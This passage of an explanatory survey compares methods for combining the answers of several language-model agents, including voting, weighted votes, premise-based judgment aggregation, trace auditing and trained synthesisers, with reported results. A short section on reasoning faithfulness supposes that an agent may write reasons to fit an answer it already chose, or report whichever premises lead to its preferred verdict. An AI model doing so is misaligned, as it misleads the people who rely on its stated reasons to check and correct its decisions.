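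Comparing the panel with its best member is also a little unfair to voting, because a team can identify that member only if it already knows many correct answers. The nine models were right 67.5% of the time on average, so voting gained 4.5 percentage points over picking a model at random.

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) presents a more favourable case. Four models from different developers (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) each solved every problem once, without seeing the others' work, and the most common answer won.

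| Test | All four give the same wrong answer | Accuracy when all four agree |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (competition mathematics) | 0% | 100% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0.4% | 99.5% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 3.0% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge, ten options) | 14.3% | 70.2% |

The models agreed unanimously on 85% of MATH-500 problems, so a team could accept those answers and examine only the rest. Relying on agreement was less safe on OlympiadBench, a set of harder math problems, where all four models gave the same wrong answer 4.0% of the time, more often than in science.

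Liu's panel may be better at science and general knowledge than its scores of 36.9% on GPQA and 45.8% on MMLU-Pro suggest. Kaesberg and colleagues measured 45.2% and 57.5% for a single Llama 3 70B, a much older model, on different samples of questions from these tests, so the prompts or the grading may have lowered the panel's scores. Liu examined the six GPQA questions on which all four models agreed on an answer that was marked wrong. Two of those answers were correct but in an unexpected format. The other four came from habits the models shared. In one, all the models gave an energy per mole, while the answer key gave it per gram.

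Errors in Liu's panel were also strongly correlated, with an average correlation of 0.47 between models from different developers. Voting worked better there because a vote goes wrong only if members give the same wrong answer, and a mathematics problem with an open answer has many possible wrong answers. If two of four members are right and the other two make different mistakes, the correct answer wins with two votes against one for each wrong answer. With only three options, as in Kohli's main test, members who are wrong often choose the same answer, and on a yes-or-no question they always do.

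This makes the release review a hard case for voting. Suppose each agent is right about r 70% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.47. If some questions are harder than others in the way Liu's mathematical model assumes, all three agents are wrong 14% of the time, compared with 2.7% if their errors were independent. The majority is right 71.6% of the time instead of 78.4%, so voting loses most of its advantage over a single agent.

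Correlated errors weaken self-consistency even more, because repeated samples from one model had an error correlation of 0.68. By Kohli's formula, 32 samples from one model count as about 1.45 independent votes, and one answer from each of four different models counts as about 1.66. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, 32 samples from one model scored 43.3%, while one answer from each of four different models scored 70.0%. Some of that gap comes from differences in strength between the models, but when Liu compared panels of equal size and equal average accuracy, mixed panels still scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher on this test.

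### Weighted votes

A plain count gives a weak member as much say as a strong one, and it counts a repeated mistake as fresh evidence. A weighted vote can address both problems and remains a fixed rule that anyone can check. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, give a member who is right with probability x, on questions with K options, the weight

w = ln((K − 1) × x / (1 − x)).

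They prove that no other rule is more accurate on average if the members' answers are independent once the correct answer is fixed. On yes-or-no questions, a member who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, so the stronger member outvotes two weaker ones but not three. If all members are equally accurate, the rule is a plain vote. If one member's weight exceeds the others' combined, the rule always follows that member, which makes it a dictatorship in the sense of the earlier theorems.

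These weights require each member's accuracy, which a team often does not know. Ai and colleagues estimate it from how often the members agree. They also adapt a method that Prelec and colleagues proposed in 2017 to help human crowds overcome a common misconception. That method asks members to predict each other's answers and chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that receives more votes than predicted. Ai and colleagues found that this did worse than a plain vote in their setting, so they reversed it. Rather than asking the models for predictions, they use the models' answers to many questions to estimate how likely one model is to give an answer when another gives a different one. From this they calculate how many votes they would expect each answer to receive if the other members had answered differently, and they choose the answer that exceeds its expected total by the most.

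In one of their examples, two members are always right and two guess between two options. If both guessers choose the wrong option, a plain vote is tied at two each. But the two reliable members have always agreed in the past, while the guessers' answers don't help predict anyone else's. The expected totals are 1.67 votes for the correct answer and 2.33 for the wrong one, so the method picks the correct one.

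The gains on real tasks were small. With GPT-4o and three smaller models, the best of these methods improved on a plain vote by 0.5 to 1.5 points across three data sets. It helped more on questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option. On those, it raised accuracy from 17.2% to 24.8%.

Kohli doubts that any reweighting can improve accuracy much. Weighting by accuracy raised the nine-model panel's score from 72.0% to 72.2%. A standard method that infers each member's error rates from how the members agree closed 10.5% of the gap to independent voting on one task but lowered accuracy on another. No stable method closed more than 11% of the gap. A method that used the correlations between members closed 20.6% on one task but did worse than a plain vote on another.

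Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, had more success by giving weights to pairs of members as well as to individuals. Let Jⱼ be 1 if member j votes yes and 0 if it votes no. The collective answer is yes when

b₀ + Σ aⱼJⱼ + Σ bⱼₖJⱼJₖ ≥ 0,

where the second sum runs over all pairs. The pair weight bⱼₖ is positive if j and k have a stronger tendency to vote yes together when the true answer is yes, and negative if that tendency is stronger when it is no. If the tendency is the same in both cases, the pair weight is zero and the method allows for the overlap when it estimates the other weights.

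Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, judged whether passages were relevant to a question, whether comments were toxic and whether summaries were correct. The new rule was right 90% of the time on relevance, 79% on toxicity and 68% on summaries. An ordinary weighted vote was right 82%, 72% and 61% of the time, and a plain vote 80%, 69% and 60%. Fitting the rule required 1,000 to 3,000 examples from the same task, but not their correct answers.

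This result is evidence against Kohli's view that the limit lies in the votes, not in how they are counted. However, Kohli did not test this rule, and the two studies used different tasks. A team would have to try the rule on its own questions, and a team that reviews software changes may not have thousands of similar cases. The rule is also harder to follow than a count. With six members, it has six individual weights, 15 pair weights and a constant, and whoever chooses the examples influences all of them. Neither a plain count nor a weighted vote with positive weights can overturn a unanimous mistake, and a plain count also discards a correct answer that only a minority found.

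### Answers that nobody can count

Counting votes requires a way to tell whether two answers are the same. This is easy for numbers and multiple-choice questions, but three long research reports will not match word for word, so each would get one vote. When Choi and colleagues asked agents to summarise news articles, they had no votes to count, so they reported the score of the best agent in each round, which barely changed during the debate. Their evidence that voting does as well as debate therefore does not extend to such tasks.

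One remedy is to group answers that mean roughly the same thing, but the grouping can then decide the result. Suppose five agents review a change. Two recommend blocking it, two recommend releasing it to a few users first, and one recommends a full release. If a limited release counts as a release, release wins by three to two. If it counts as a refusal to release, blocking wins by four to one. If it counts as a separate answer, blocking and limited release tie with two votes each.

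Programs are easier to group because a computer can run them. Liu treated two programs as the same answer if they produced identical outputs on a shared set of inputs. When all the models' programs matched, they passed separate tests 95.2% of the time, compared with 52.9% when the models were split.

Members can also vote on each other's complete answers, as they did in the experiments by Kaesberg and colleagues. The main alternative for open-ended tasks is to have a deciding agent select an answer. With either method, the winning text comes from one member.

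## The case for settling the reasons first

When the group adopts one member's text, it also adopts that member's reasons, which most of the other members may reject. The premise-based procedure gives the group reasons that a majority accepts.

Dietrich and Mongin (2010), in *The premiss-based approach to judgment aggregation*, define the procedure for any set of questions. Let X be the statements under consideration and P the part of X that the group treats as premises. If P contains a statement, it also contains its negation. The group first collects the premises that more than half of its n members accept,

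M = {φ in P : more than n/2 members accept φ},

and then adds every other statement that follows from them:

F(J₁, …, Jₙ) = M ∪ {φ in X but not in P : M entails φ}.

In the release review, P contains p, q and their negations. The majority accepts p and q, so r follows by the team's definition, and the group approves the release. Votes on r don't affect the result, so a pipeline can ask each agent only about p and q and compute r with a line of code.

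With an odd number of members, the result is consistent as long as P contains no minimally inconsistent set of three or more statements, but it may be incomplete. For example, if good tests and compatible data were necessary but not sufficient for a safe release, a group that accepted both would have no verdict on r.

### Why a group might need its own reasons

Pettit pointed out in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* that the ideal of deciding by discussion is ambiguous. Suppose everyone in a group agrees that a conclusion holds exactly when certain premises do. The members could debate the premises and then each vote on the conclusion, which makes each member's judgments consistent. Or they could vote on the premises and let the result settle the conclusion, which makes the group's judgments consistent.

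The argument for the second method starts from groups that have to justify their decisions. List and Pettit give the example of a promotions committee, which has to judge whether a candidate is qualified, has enough experience and will work well with colleagues before deciding whether to promote them. Other examples are trusts that follow written instructions and companies bound by policies their shareholders approved. Some groups, such as political parties and churches, may have no rules imposed on them, but they still have to explain themselves to their members and to outsiders. All of these groups need decisions that fit the reasons they give.

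A vote on the conclusion can't guarantee that the verdict rests on a reason most of the agents accept. In the release review, it blocks the change even though no reason for doing so has majority support. The premise-based procedure gives every verdict such a reason, so anyone who disagrees knows what to dispute. For example, an engineer who shows that the data are incompatible overturns q and therefore the approval.

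Supporters of voting on the verdict can reply that a pipeline could publish the members' separate reasons. B's and C's reports would give the engineers two things to check, which may be all they need. Pettit's argument is stronger when other decisions build on the group's reasons. If later agents must decide whether a second change can use the same data format, they can use a recorded judgment on q but not an unexplained "block".

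Courts are in that position, since their reasoning guides later cases, but legal scholars have not agreed on a method. Mongin thinks this casts doubt on the belief that a court with several judges is wiser than a single judge, for whom the two methods always give the same result.

### When every member rejects the conclusion

In the hardest case for the premise-based procedure, three workers vote on whether to give up a pay rise to fund a guard against electrocution. They will give it up only if all three premises in the table hold.

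| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Worker 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Worker 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

The procedure commits all three workers to a sacrifice that each thinks is a mistake. In the release review, at least A agreed with its result.

A defender can answer that the workers don't agree on why they are refusing. If a safety inspector asks why the company left the machine unguarded, two of the three workers will reject whatever reason it gives. This shows that the refusal is hard to justify as a group decision, but it doesn't show that the sacrifice is wise or explain why people should make a sacrifice that none of them accepts.

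List and Pettit note that the same pattern arises when any one of several reasons is enough for a conclusion, which is normal in code review. Suppose a change is unsafe if it opens a security hole, corrupts data or breaks the login page. Three agents each find a different fault and deny the other two. All three call the change unsafe, but a majority denies each fault, so the change is released if the agents vote on the premises. This is especially bad if an agent found its fault by running a test that the others never ran, because their "no" then means only that they saw nothing. A designer can reduce this problem by letting agents abstain on questions they have not examined.

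Dietrich and Mongin asked whether some other way of deciding the premises would avoid such results. They require two things:

- Independence on P: the group's judgment on a premise depends only on the members' judgments on that premise.
- Unanimity preservation: the group accepts any statement that all its members accept, whether or not it is a premise.

The second requirement applies only when everyone agrees, so it gives votes on the conclusion very little power. Even so, Dietrich and Mongin proved that the two requirements together can rule out every rule except dictatorships, either over the premises or over all the statements. This depends on how tightly the premises are connected. One of their conditions is the chain of implications from the canonical theorem, which here must run from every premise to every other.

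Two premises and a conclusion that both are true, as in the release review, do not meet that condition. The workers' three premises don't meet it either, so a rule that satisfies both requirements exists for them. Under the veto rule, for example, the workers would reject all three premises and keep their pay rise, but a single mistaken sceptic could defeat a premise.

### What makes a statement a premise

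In the release review, r is equivalent to p and q together. Pigozzi (2006), in *Belief Merging and the Discursive Dilemma*, pointed out that with such an equivalence, a majority vote on the premises can contradict a majority vote on the conclusion, even though the premises and conclusion have the same logical content. She turned to a technique that computer scientists use to merge databases that contradict each other. This technique does not need to separate premises from conclusions.

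The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* applies one form of the technique to the court case. This form gives the same results as the rule Slavkovik describes, which picks the consistent set of answers closest to the reports. The rule measures closeness by the Hamming distance, the number of answers on which two sets differ.

This method upholds the workers' unanimous refusal. Approving the sacrifice would contradict two of each worker's answers, six in total, while adopting any one worker's report would contradict only four. But the three reports tie, as those of A, B and C do in the release review. So the workers would keep their pay rise without settling which premise is false, just as they would if they voted on the conclusion.

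In 2012, Duddy and Piggins objected that the Hamming distance can count one disagreement twice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If two agents both think the data are compatible but disagree about the tests, they must also disagree about the release, so the distance between them is two even though they have only one real dispute. Duddy and Piggins proposed counting the smallest number of logically coherent changes that turn one report into the other.

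With this measure, the release review is no longer tied. A's report is one change away from B's and one from C's, for a total of two. B's and C's reports each total three, and rejecting everything totals four, so the group adopts A's report and approves the release. In these examples, counting coherent changes is the same as counting disagreements about the premises alone. The workers therefore also make the sacrifice, which totals three changes, against four for any of their own reports. The method gives the same result as the premise-based one, including in its worst case, even though it doesn't require anyone to label the premises.

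List and Pettit had conceded four years before Pigozzi's paper that nothing marks a statement as a premise. Premises should be logically independent, so that any combination of answers is possible, but several sets of statements may meet this condition. Some people also find a compound claim easier to judge than its parts. List and Pettit therefore recommend the procedure only where members can agree which statements come first. The release team can agree, because it defined r in terms of p and q before any agent reported.

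A poor choice of premises can produce absurd results even when every member is consistent. Dietrich and Mongin consider what happens if the group votes on the conclusion as a premise and derives the rule that defines it from the other premises. In the release review, a majority would accept each of p, q and "not r", which together imply that the team's definition of r is false, although all three agents accept it.

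Another proposal is to combine the evidence behind the judgments rather than the judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this proposal to Williamson, who argued in 2009 that it would lead to the right decision. Language models make something like this practical because they write out their reasoning at length and software can compare the texts.

### Comparing the reasoning where it diverges

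*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentAuditor, a method that replaces the final vote with a check of the points where the agents' reasoning diverges. It works on traces, the reasoning each agent writes before its answer.

1. The software splits each trace into short steps, such as one calculation or one factual claim.
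2. It adds the traces one at a time to a tree. If a step is similar enough in meaning to a step already at that point in the tree, the two merge. If not, the new step starts a branch. The tree also records which agents took each branch.
3. Wherever the tree divides, the software puts together a short packet with the shared steps before the split and the next few steps on each branch.
4. A model called the auditor reads the packet and picks the more reliable branch. Its instructions tell it to look for wrong facts or arithmetic, gaps in logic, ignored conditions, unsupported assumptions and padding.
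5. The process repeats at each later split until it reaches an answer. The system can also keep several branches alive and choose between their answers at the end, with the most popular answer as a fallback.

Yang and colleagues also trained the auditor not to defer to the majority. They collected splits in which one branch led to the known correct answer and another to a wrong one, and balanced the examples so that a branch's popularity did not reveal whether it led to the correct answer.

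They tested the method with four existing multi-agent systems on school mathematics, two sets of competition mathematics and a general knowledge test. It beat majority voting by an average of about 3.2 percentage points. On average, a judge model that read every trace in full did no better than voting. The auditor also used fewer tokens (word fragments) than the judge, 973 per question against 1,762.

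The gain comes from questions on which only a minority of agents was right:

| Share of questions answered correctly | School mathematics: majority right | School mathematics: only a minority right | AMC competition: majority right | AMC competition: only a minority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Judge that reads whole traces | 89.6% | 6.7% | 83.3% | 72.7% |
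| AgentAuditor | 97.3% | 65.4% | 91.7% | 81.8% |

Voting scores 0% in two of these columns because they contain only questions that the majority got wrong. The auditor's lead over the judge is more informative, and its size depends heavily on the test.

The agents were small models from 2024, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On school mathematics, the method gained 3.3 to 4.1 points with the weakest model but only 0.4 to 0.7 with the strongest, which already scored above 92% by voting. Stronger models might still benefit on harder questions, but the experiments don't test this. The auditor was trained on questions with known answers, which voting doesn't need. Training raised its lead over voting from 2.5 to 4.4 points on a test that requires combining several facts, and from 1.1 to 3.5 points on a trivia test.

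No method of choosing between reports can help if all of them are wrong. When voting produced a wrong answer, none of the three agents had found the correct one in 83% of cases on the test of combined facts and 76% on the trivia test.

AgentAuditor differs from a premise-based vote because the auditor, rather than a majority, decides which step is right. The auditor is therefore a deciding agent, although it decides one disputed step at a time. Its prompt includes an instruction to ignore popularity but also lists how many agents support each branch.

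In the release review, AgentAuditor can also discard a view that a premise-based vote would count. Suppose the agents discuss the tests first. A and B share a branch on which the tests are adequate, and C is alone on the other. If the auditor chooses A and B's branch, it next compares their views on the data, and C's view that the data are compatible no longer counts. In a premise-based vote, that view gives q its majority. However, AgentAuditor can return only an answer that some agent gave, so it could never impose the pay sacrifice on the three workers.

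### Weighing steps by how many agents share them

*Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a method closer to counting. Four small models from different developers each wrote three traces independently. A larger model then turned each of the 12 traces into a graph that links every step to the steps it rests on. To merge the graphs into one, software grouped steps with similar meanings, and a model checked that the grouped steps were equivalent.

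Each step c receives a weight W(c). Let α(c) be the share of traces that contain the step. A fact that rests on nothing else has the weight α(c). For any other step,

W(c) = α(c) × (average weight of the premises in its best-supported set).

Different traces may derive the same step from different premises, and only the set of premises with the highest average weight counts. For example, if 8 of 12 traces contain a step and its best set of premises has an average weight of 0.5, the step's weight is 8/12 × 0.5, or about 0.33. The answer with the highest weight wins, and a majority vote breaks ties.

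In a simplified version of the release review, two of three traces contain p and two contain q, so p and q each have a weight of 2/3. Only A concludes that the change is safe, so that verdict gets 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. B and C both conclude that it is unsafe, but each relies on a fault that appears in only one trace, so their verdict gets 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. The majority vote then breaks the tie and blocks the release. A premise-based vote approves the release because it ignores how many agents reached each verdict.

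The method also differs from a premise-based vote, in which every member answers yes or no to every premise. Here, a step that only two of 12 traces mention has low support, even if the models that wrote the other ten would have accepted it if asked. As with AgentAuditor, an answer can win only if at least one trace reached it.

On seven sets of questions, Reasoning Consensus was right 69.4% of the time and majority voting 69.0%. The two methods that let models build on one another's responses scored 69.5% and 70.3%. Over three runs of 1,619 questions, Reasoning Consensus corrected 110 of majority voting's wrong answers and replaced 91 of its right answers with wrong ones.

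The graph did best on questions about tax law, science and medicine, where it was right and voting was wrong 58 times, and the reverse happened 33 times. Correct traces on such questions tend to cite the same facts and rules. In stories with many clues, correct traces often take different routes, so their steps support one another less. Votes tied on 5.3% of all questions. On these, the graph was right 49.4% of the time, compared with 40.9% for a random tie-break.

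The method used about four times as many tokens as voting to achieve this small gain in accuracy. It also needs a capable model to extract the steps. With a weaker model, accuracy fell to 68.3%, slightly below voting in the same run.

The better argument for the graph is that people can check it. In one tax case, eight of 12 traces wrongly assumed that Alice was the taxpayer and concluded that a rule about relatives did not apply. A vote shows only the eight-to-four split, while the graph shows the step where the traces disagree, so a reader can compare that step with the statute.

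Parulekar and colleagues asked 18 student volunteers to find the main step behind the majority's answer and the point where the two sides diverged. The students were about as accurate with the graph (82%) as with a vote tally and the 12 traces (82%) or a debate transcript (79%). They were faster with the graph, taking a median of 3.4 minutes per question, compared with 5.1 with the tally and traces and 4.4 with the transcript. Fourteen preferred the graph for future use.

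These results support Pettit's concern with justification more than any claim that combining reasons makes answers more accurate. Parulekar and colleagues stress that their weights measure corroboration, not verification, and that a false step shared by several models gains weight just as a correct one does.

### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

Both methods depend on how well the text represents an agent's reasons. Software can distort those reasons when it breaks a trace into steps. Volunteers in Parulekar and colleagues' study compared 90 extracted steps with the original traces and judged 64% fully grounded in the text, 32% partly grounded and 3% unsupported.

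The trace may also be a poor record of how the model reached its answer, because nothing guarantees that the answer depends on the reasons the model writes. By late 2026, frontier models increasingly solved hard problems without visible reasoning. If a model lists its reasons after reaching an answer this way, they may be accurate, incomplete or written to fit the answer.

This is not always a problem for justification. The validity of a mathematical proof doesn't depend on how its author discovered it, and an engineer can check whether the data are compatible without knowing how an agent concluded that they are. Pettit's argument requires reasons that support the decision, not a history of each member's thinking.

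Reasoning Consensus assumes that agreement on the steps is stronger evidence than agreement on the answer alone. But if models tend to add the customary steps after settling on an answer, matching traces may reflect similar writing habits rather than separate routes to the same result.

Whether a stated reason actually produced the verdict also matters when someone acts on that reason. If B says it blocked the release because of the data format, the engineers will expect B to approve a version with the format fixed. If something else produced the verdict, fixing the format won't change it. A team can test this by giving B both versions and comparing the verdicts.

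A premise-based vote avoids part of the problem. Code derives the group's verdict from p and q, so the group's stated reasons produce its decision. But each agent may have reached its "yes" to p in ways nobody can see. An agent that has already decided to block the release may report whichever premises lead to that verdict.

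## The case for letting one agent decide

Whether agents vote on the reasons or the verdict, their "yes" and "no" answers are counted without checking the evidence behind them. Suppose agent B in the release review ran the change on a copy of the stored data and kept the error message, while A and C only read the code. B still loses the vote on q by two to one. A deciding agent can read the error message, notice that A and C have no evidence against it, and accept B's answer. With the right tools, it can also repeat B's test.

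A deciding agent can combine reports too. If it confirms both the fault B reported in the data handling and the one C reported in the tests, it can block the release and ask for two repairs, although B and C each asked for only one. It can also use reports that can't be counted as votes, such as those from specialists who each examined a different part of the change.

Voting discards many correct answers. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, had a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, attempt the 30 problems of the AIME 2025 mathematics competition many times and grouped its solutions into sets of eight. A single solution was right 35.7% of the time, and the most common answer in a set 45.9% of the time. But 61.4% of the sets contained at least one correct answer, so in about 15% of sets a correct answer lost the vote. AgentAuditor recovers some such answers, and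 a deciding agent that reads everything might recover more.

### Mixing models or repeating the best one

In 2024, Junlin Wang and colleagues introduced Mixture-of-Agents, a layered pipeline that blends responses from several different models. They reported that it beat any single model and set new records on three tests of open-ended responses. In 2025, Li and colleagues replied with Self-MoA, which instead gives the aggregator several responses from one strong model. In their experiments, Self-MoA consistently did better than mixing models.

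Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, offer an explanation for the conflict. Both groups varied the members but always used synthesis to combine their responses. A mixed team tends to produce some responses better than the best model's usual work and some worse. Whether mixing helps therefore depends on how well the aggregator can distinguish the better responses from the worse ones.

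### How good the selector has to be

Their model describes an aggregator that selects one response. Let μᵢ be the expected quality of member i's response. The team mean is the expected quality of a response picked at random from a team T of n members,

M(T) = (μ₁ + … + μₙ) / n.

The team best, O(T), is the expected quality of whichever response turns out to be best on each question. It can be higher than the average quality of the strongest member, because different members may do best on different questions. Selector quality s measures how far the aggregator gets from the mean towards the best:

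s = (expected quality of the selected response − M(T)) / (O(T) − M(T)).

Picking at random gives s = 0, and always picking the best response gives s = 1. Rearranging the definition gives the expected quality of the pipeline's answer,

Q(T, s) = s × O(T) + (1 − s) × M(T).

The alternative is to use only the best single model, with expected quality μ_best. Setting Q(T, s) equal to μ_best and solving for s gives the threshold above which the mixed team is better:

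s* = (μ_best − M(T)) / (O(T) − M(T)).

Suppose the best single model has a quality of 0.75, the team mean is 0.60 and the team best is 0.90. Then s* is 0.15/0.30, or 0.5. A selector with s = 0.7 gives an average quality of 0.81, which justifies the team. With s = 0.3 the average is only 0.69, and the designer should use the best single model alone.

The same formula shows when a weak member is worth adding. Suppose a new member lowers the team mean to 0.55 but raises the team best to 0.93 by sometimes finding what the others miss. With s = 0.7, average quality rises from 0.81 to 0.816. With s = 0.5, it falls from 0.75 to 0.74.

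The equation for Q is true by definition, so the model makes predictions only if s stays roughly the same from team to team. Maryanskyy and colleagues also assume that copies of one model respond so similarly that a selector has nothing to choose between. This may be true of essays and advice, but it is clearly false for hard mathematics. In the AIME experiment, all eight solutions came from the same model, yet the team mean was 35.7% and the team best was 61.4%.

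### Selection, voting and synthesis compared

Maryanskyy and colleagues then tested five combinations of team and aggregator on 42 tasks, with six each from coding, creative writing, ethics and policy, mathematics and logic, reasoning, science, and summarisation. Each team had three members, and the pipelines combined their responses in one of three ways:

- Selection: a panel of three other models (Claude Sonnet, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2) compared the responses in pairs, and a statistical model turned the panel's preferences into a winner.
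- Voting: each member picked the best of the team's responses, and a random choice broke ties.
- Synthesis: Claude Sonnet read all three responses and wrote a new one.

The panel also compared each pipeline's answer with one from a single call to Claude Opus. A win rate of 0.5 means the pipeline was no better than that single call.

| Team | Aggregator | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
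|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Selection | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Claude Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Voting | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Claude Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Synthesis | 0.179 | 0.312 |
| Three copies of Claude Opus | Selection | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku | Selection | 0.929 | 0.726 |

With the original judges, selection beat synthesis on all 42 tasks. Selecting among copies of Claude Opus gained almost nothing, as the model predicts.

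These original win rates overstate selection's advantage, because the judges that picked the winning response also scored it. Maryanskyy and colleagues repeated the scoring with three models not used in the selection. One of them, GPT-4o-mini, scored 99.6% of its comparisons as ties, so the main results use only the other two, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GLM-5. With these two, selection's lead over a single call shrank from 0.310 to 0.111. Selection still came first, voting second and synthesis last.

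The original judges also disagreed with one another. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two judges, where 0 means they agree no more often than chance and 1 means they always agree. It averaged 0.095 for selection from the strong mixed team. The selected responses had a win rate of 0.958 under Claude Sonnet's verdicts and 0.595 under DeepSeek's. A pipeline that let only one of these models decide might have selected quite different responses. The panel was a small group, and a fixed procedure combined its members' judgments, so its success is better evidence for having models read whole responses than for giving one model the final say.

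Voting's poor result is little evidence about how well counting matching answers works, because most of these tasks had no short answer to count. Members voted for the best text instead. If each member votes for its own text, the vote is a three-way tie and the winner is random.

The result for synthesis is harder to interpret. Maryanskyy and colleagues assumed that blending responses has a selector quality, s, of about zero, rather than deriving this from how synthesis works. Their model also confines s to the range from 0 to 1, so it cannot represent a synthesiser that writes something better than any member did. The low win rate is consistent with their assumption, but readers may instead have preferred the writing of stronger models. Claude Sonnet wrote the synthesised answers, whereas selection passed on text from Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The experiment also used one round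 of synthesis, while Mixture-of-Agents can use several.

The highest win rate came from replacing GPT-5.4 with Claude Haiku, a weaker model, which also cut the cost by 60%. Maryanskyy and colleagues had not planned this comparison and treat it as exploratory. They suggest that a weak response makes the best one easier to recognise. If so, selector quality, s, depends on which models are in the team, and a designer can't measure it with one team and rely on the result for another.

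### A trained synthesiser

Zhao and colleagues provide the best evidence for synthesis. Their system, AggLM, reads a problem and eight attempted solutions, then writes its own solution. The researchers warn it that any, all or none of the attempts may be correct, and instruct it to correct mistakes, fill gaps and combine useful ideas.

AggLM started as a copy of Qwen3-1.7B, the model that wrote the attempts. Zhao and colleagues trained it on about 40,000 mathematics problems with known answers, rewarding it only when its final answer was correct. If the most common answer were right in most training examples, the model could do well by copying it. So they used every set of attempts in which the most common answer was wrong, and added half as many in which it was right.

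| Share of problems answered correctly | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 50.9% | 35.7% | 22.5% | 22.8% |
| Selection by a 72-billion-parameter scoring model | 56.6% | 40.4% | 29.6% | 22.0% |
| Majority vote | 67.9% | 45.9% | 29.0% | 26.7% |
| Synthesis without training | 63.6% | 44.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| AggLM | 70.7% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 32.1% |
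| At least one of eight attempts correct | 76.5% | 61.4% | 36.7% | 44.3% |

HMMT is a competition run by students at Harvard and MIT, and each of the four sets has 30 problems. AggLM beat voting on all four sets, by 2.8 to 5.4 percentage points. Its lead was largest when the most common answer had few votes, and it did about as well as voting when most attempts agreed.

These results conflict with the assumption that synthesis has no selective power. On AIME 2025, the formula for s gives 0.18 for the scoring model, 0.40 for voting and 0.56 for AggLM. Even the untrained synthesiser reached 0.36. The comparison slightly favours synthesis, since some of its correct answers may not have been in the set.

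Zhao and colleagues describe one such case, a geometry problem that asks for the area of a region in the form a√b. None of the eight attempts was right, so neither voting nor selecting among them could have produced the correct answer. AggLM calculated an area of 507√3, which gave an answer of 510. Its reasoning mentioned that the attempts gave other values, including 15, 28 and 508, and briefly raised the option of switching to 508, but its final answer was 510, which was correct.

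The deciding agent did not have to be stronger than the members. When Qwen3-8B, a larger model, wrote the attempts, the small AggLM still beat the vote on all four competitions, by 0.8 to 8.4 points. It also used fewer tokens, about 3,000 per synthesis compared with over 10,000 for each attempt by the small model. Extra training on the same problems barely improved the model that wrote the attempts (37.2% on AIME 2025), so learning to combine solutions seems to account for most of the gain.

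Mathematics suits this method because the training needs answers that a computer can check. A team that reviews software could use past releases with known outcomes, but it may have only a few hundred, and a release that caused no trouble was not necessarily safe.

Longer reports seem to require a more capable deciding agent. In *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran three complete teams of agents on each of 165 tasks that involved searching the web, reading files and writing code. GPT-4o then read all the teams' logs and wrote the final answer. This solved about nine more tasks than a single team, at roughly three times the cost. The method often beat a majority vote over the three answers and never did worse, but it missed some correct answers that a perfect selector would have found. When Qwen3-32B did every step, including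 the last, the pipeline was no better than one team because the model's very long reasoning confused it. Using GPT-4o for only the final step restored the gain.

### Recognising the better answer

An agent that only picks one of the drafts can save much effort if it chooses well. *DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026) compared four ways of choosing among drafts by five small models from 2024 and early 2025. In the simplest, GPT-4o read all five drafts and picked one. In the second, GPT-4o-mini ranked the drafts without knowing which model wrote each one. In the third, GPT-4o-mini scored them against a list of criteria. In the fourth, agents defended the drafts in a debate and GPT-4o chose the winner. The test set had 270 questions on facts, reasoning and specialist knowledge.

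GPT-4o's direct choice accounted for 82.5% of the wins, debate for 13.8%, ranking for 3.2% and scoring for 0.6%. Debate also used about 2.5 times as many tokens as the direct choice.

The size of this gap means little, because GPT-4o also judged which method had won, so it was in effect comparing a draft it had already picked with one from another method. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked the verdicts and agreed with 68.4% of them overall, but it had written some of the drafts. Two of the losing methods ran on the weaker GPT-4o-mini, so part of the gap may come from the model rather than the procedure. Kaushal and Singh wrote reference answers for all the questions, and accuracy against those would have been a better test than GPT-4o's preferences. Their results still give a designer reason to try a single direct comparison before setting up a debate.

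Agreement with experts is a harder standard, and models do badly on it when judging research ideas. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) describes a test built from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test includes only proposal pairs that a researcher scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about. Other researchers' scores agreed with that researcher's preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and no other model did measurably better than guessing.

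Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though both were among the best models on general tests of agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction, so small differences between models mean little.

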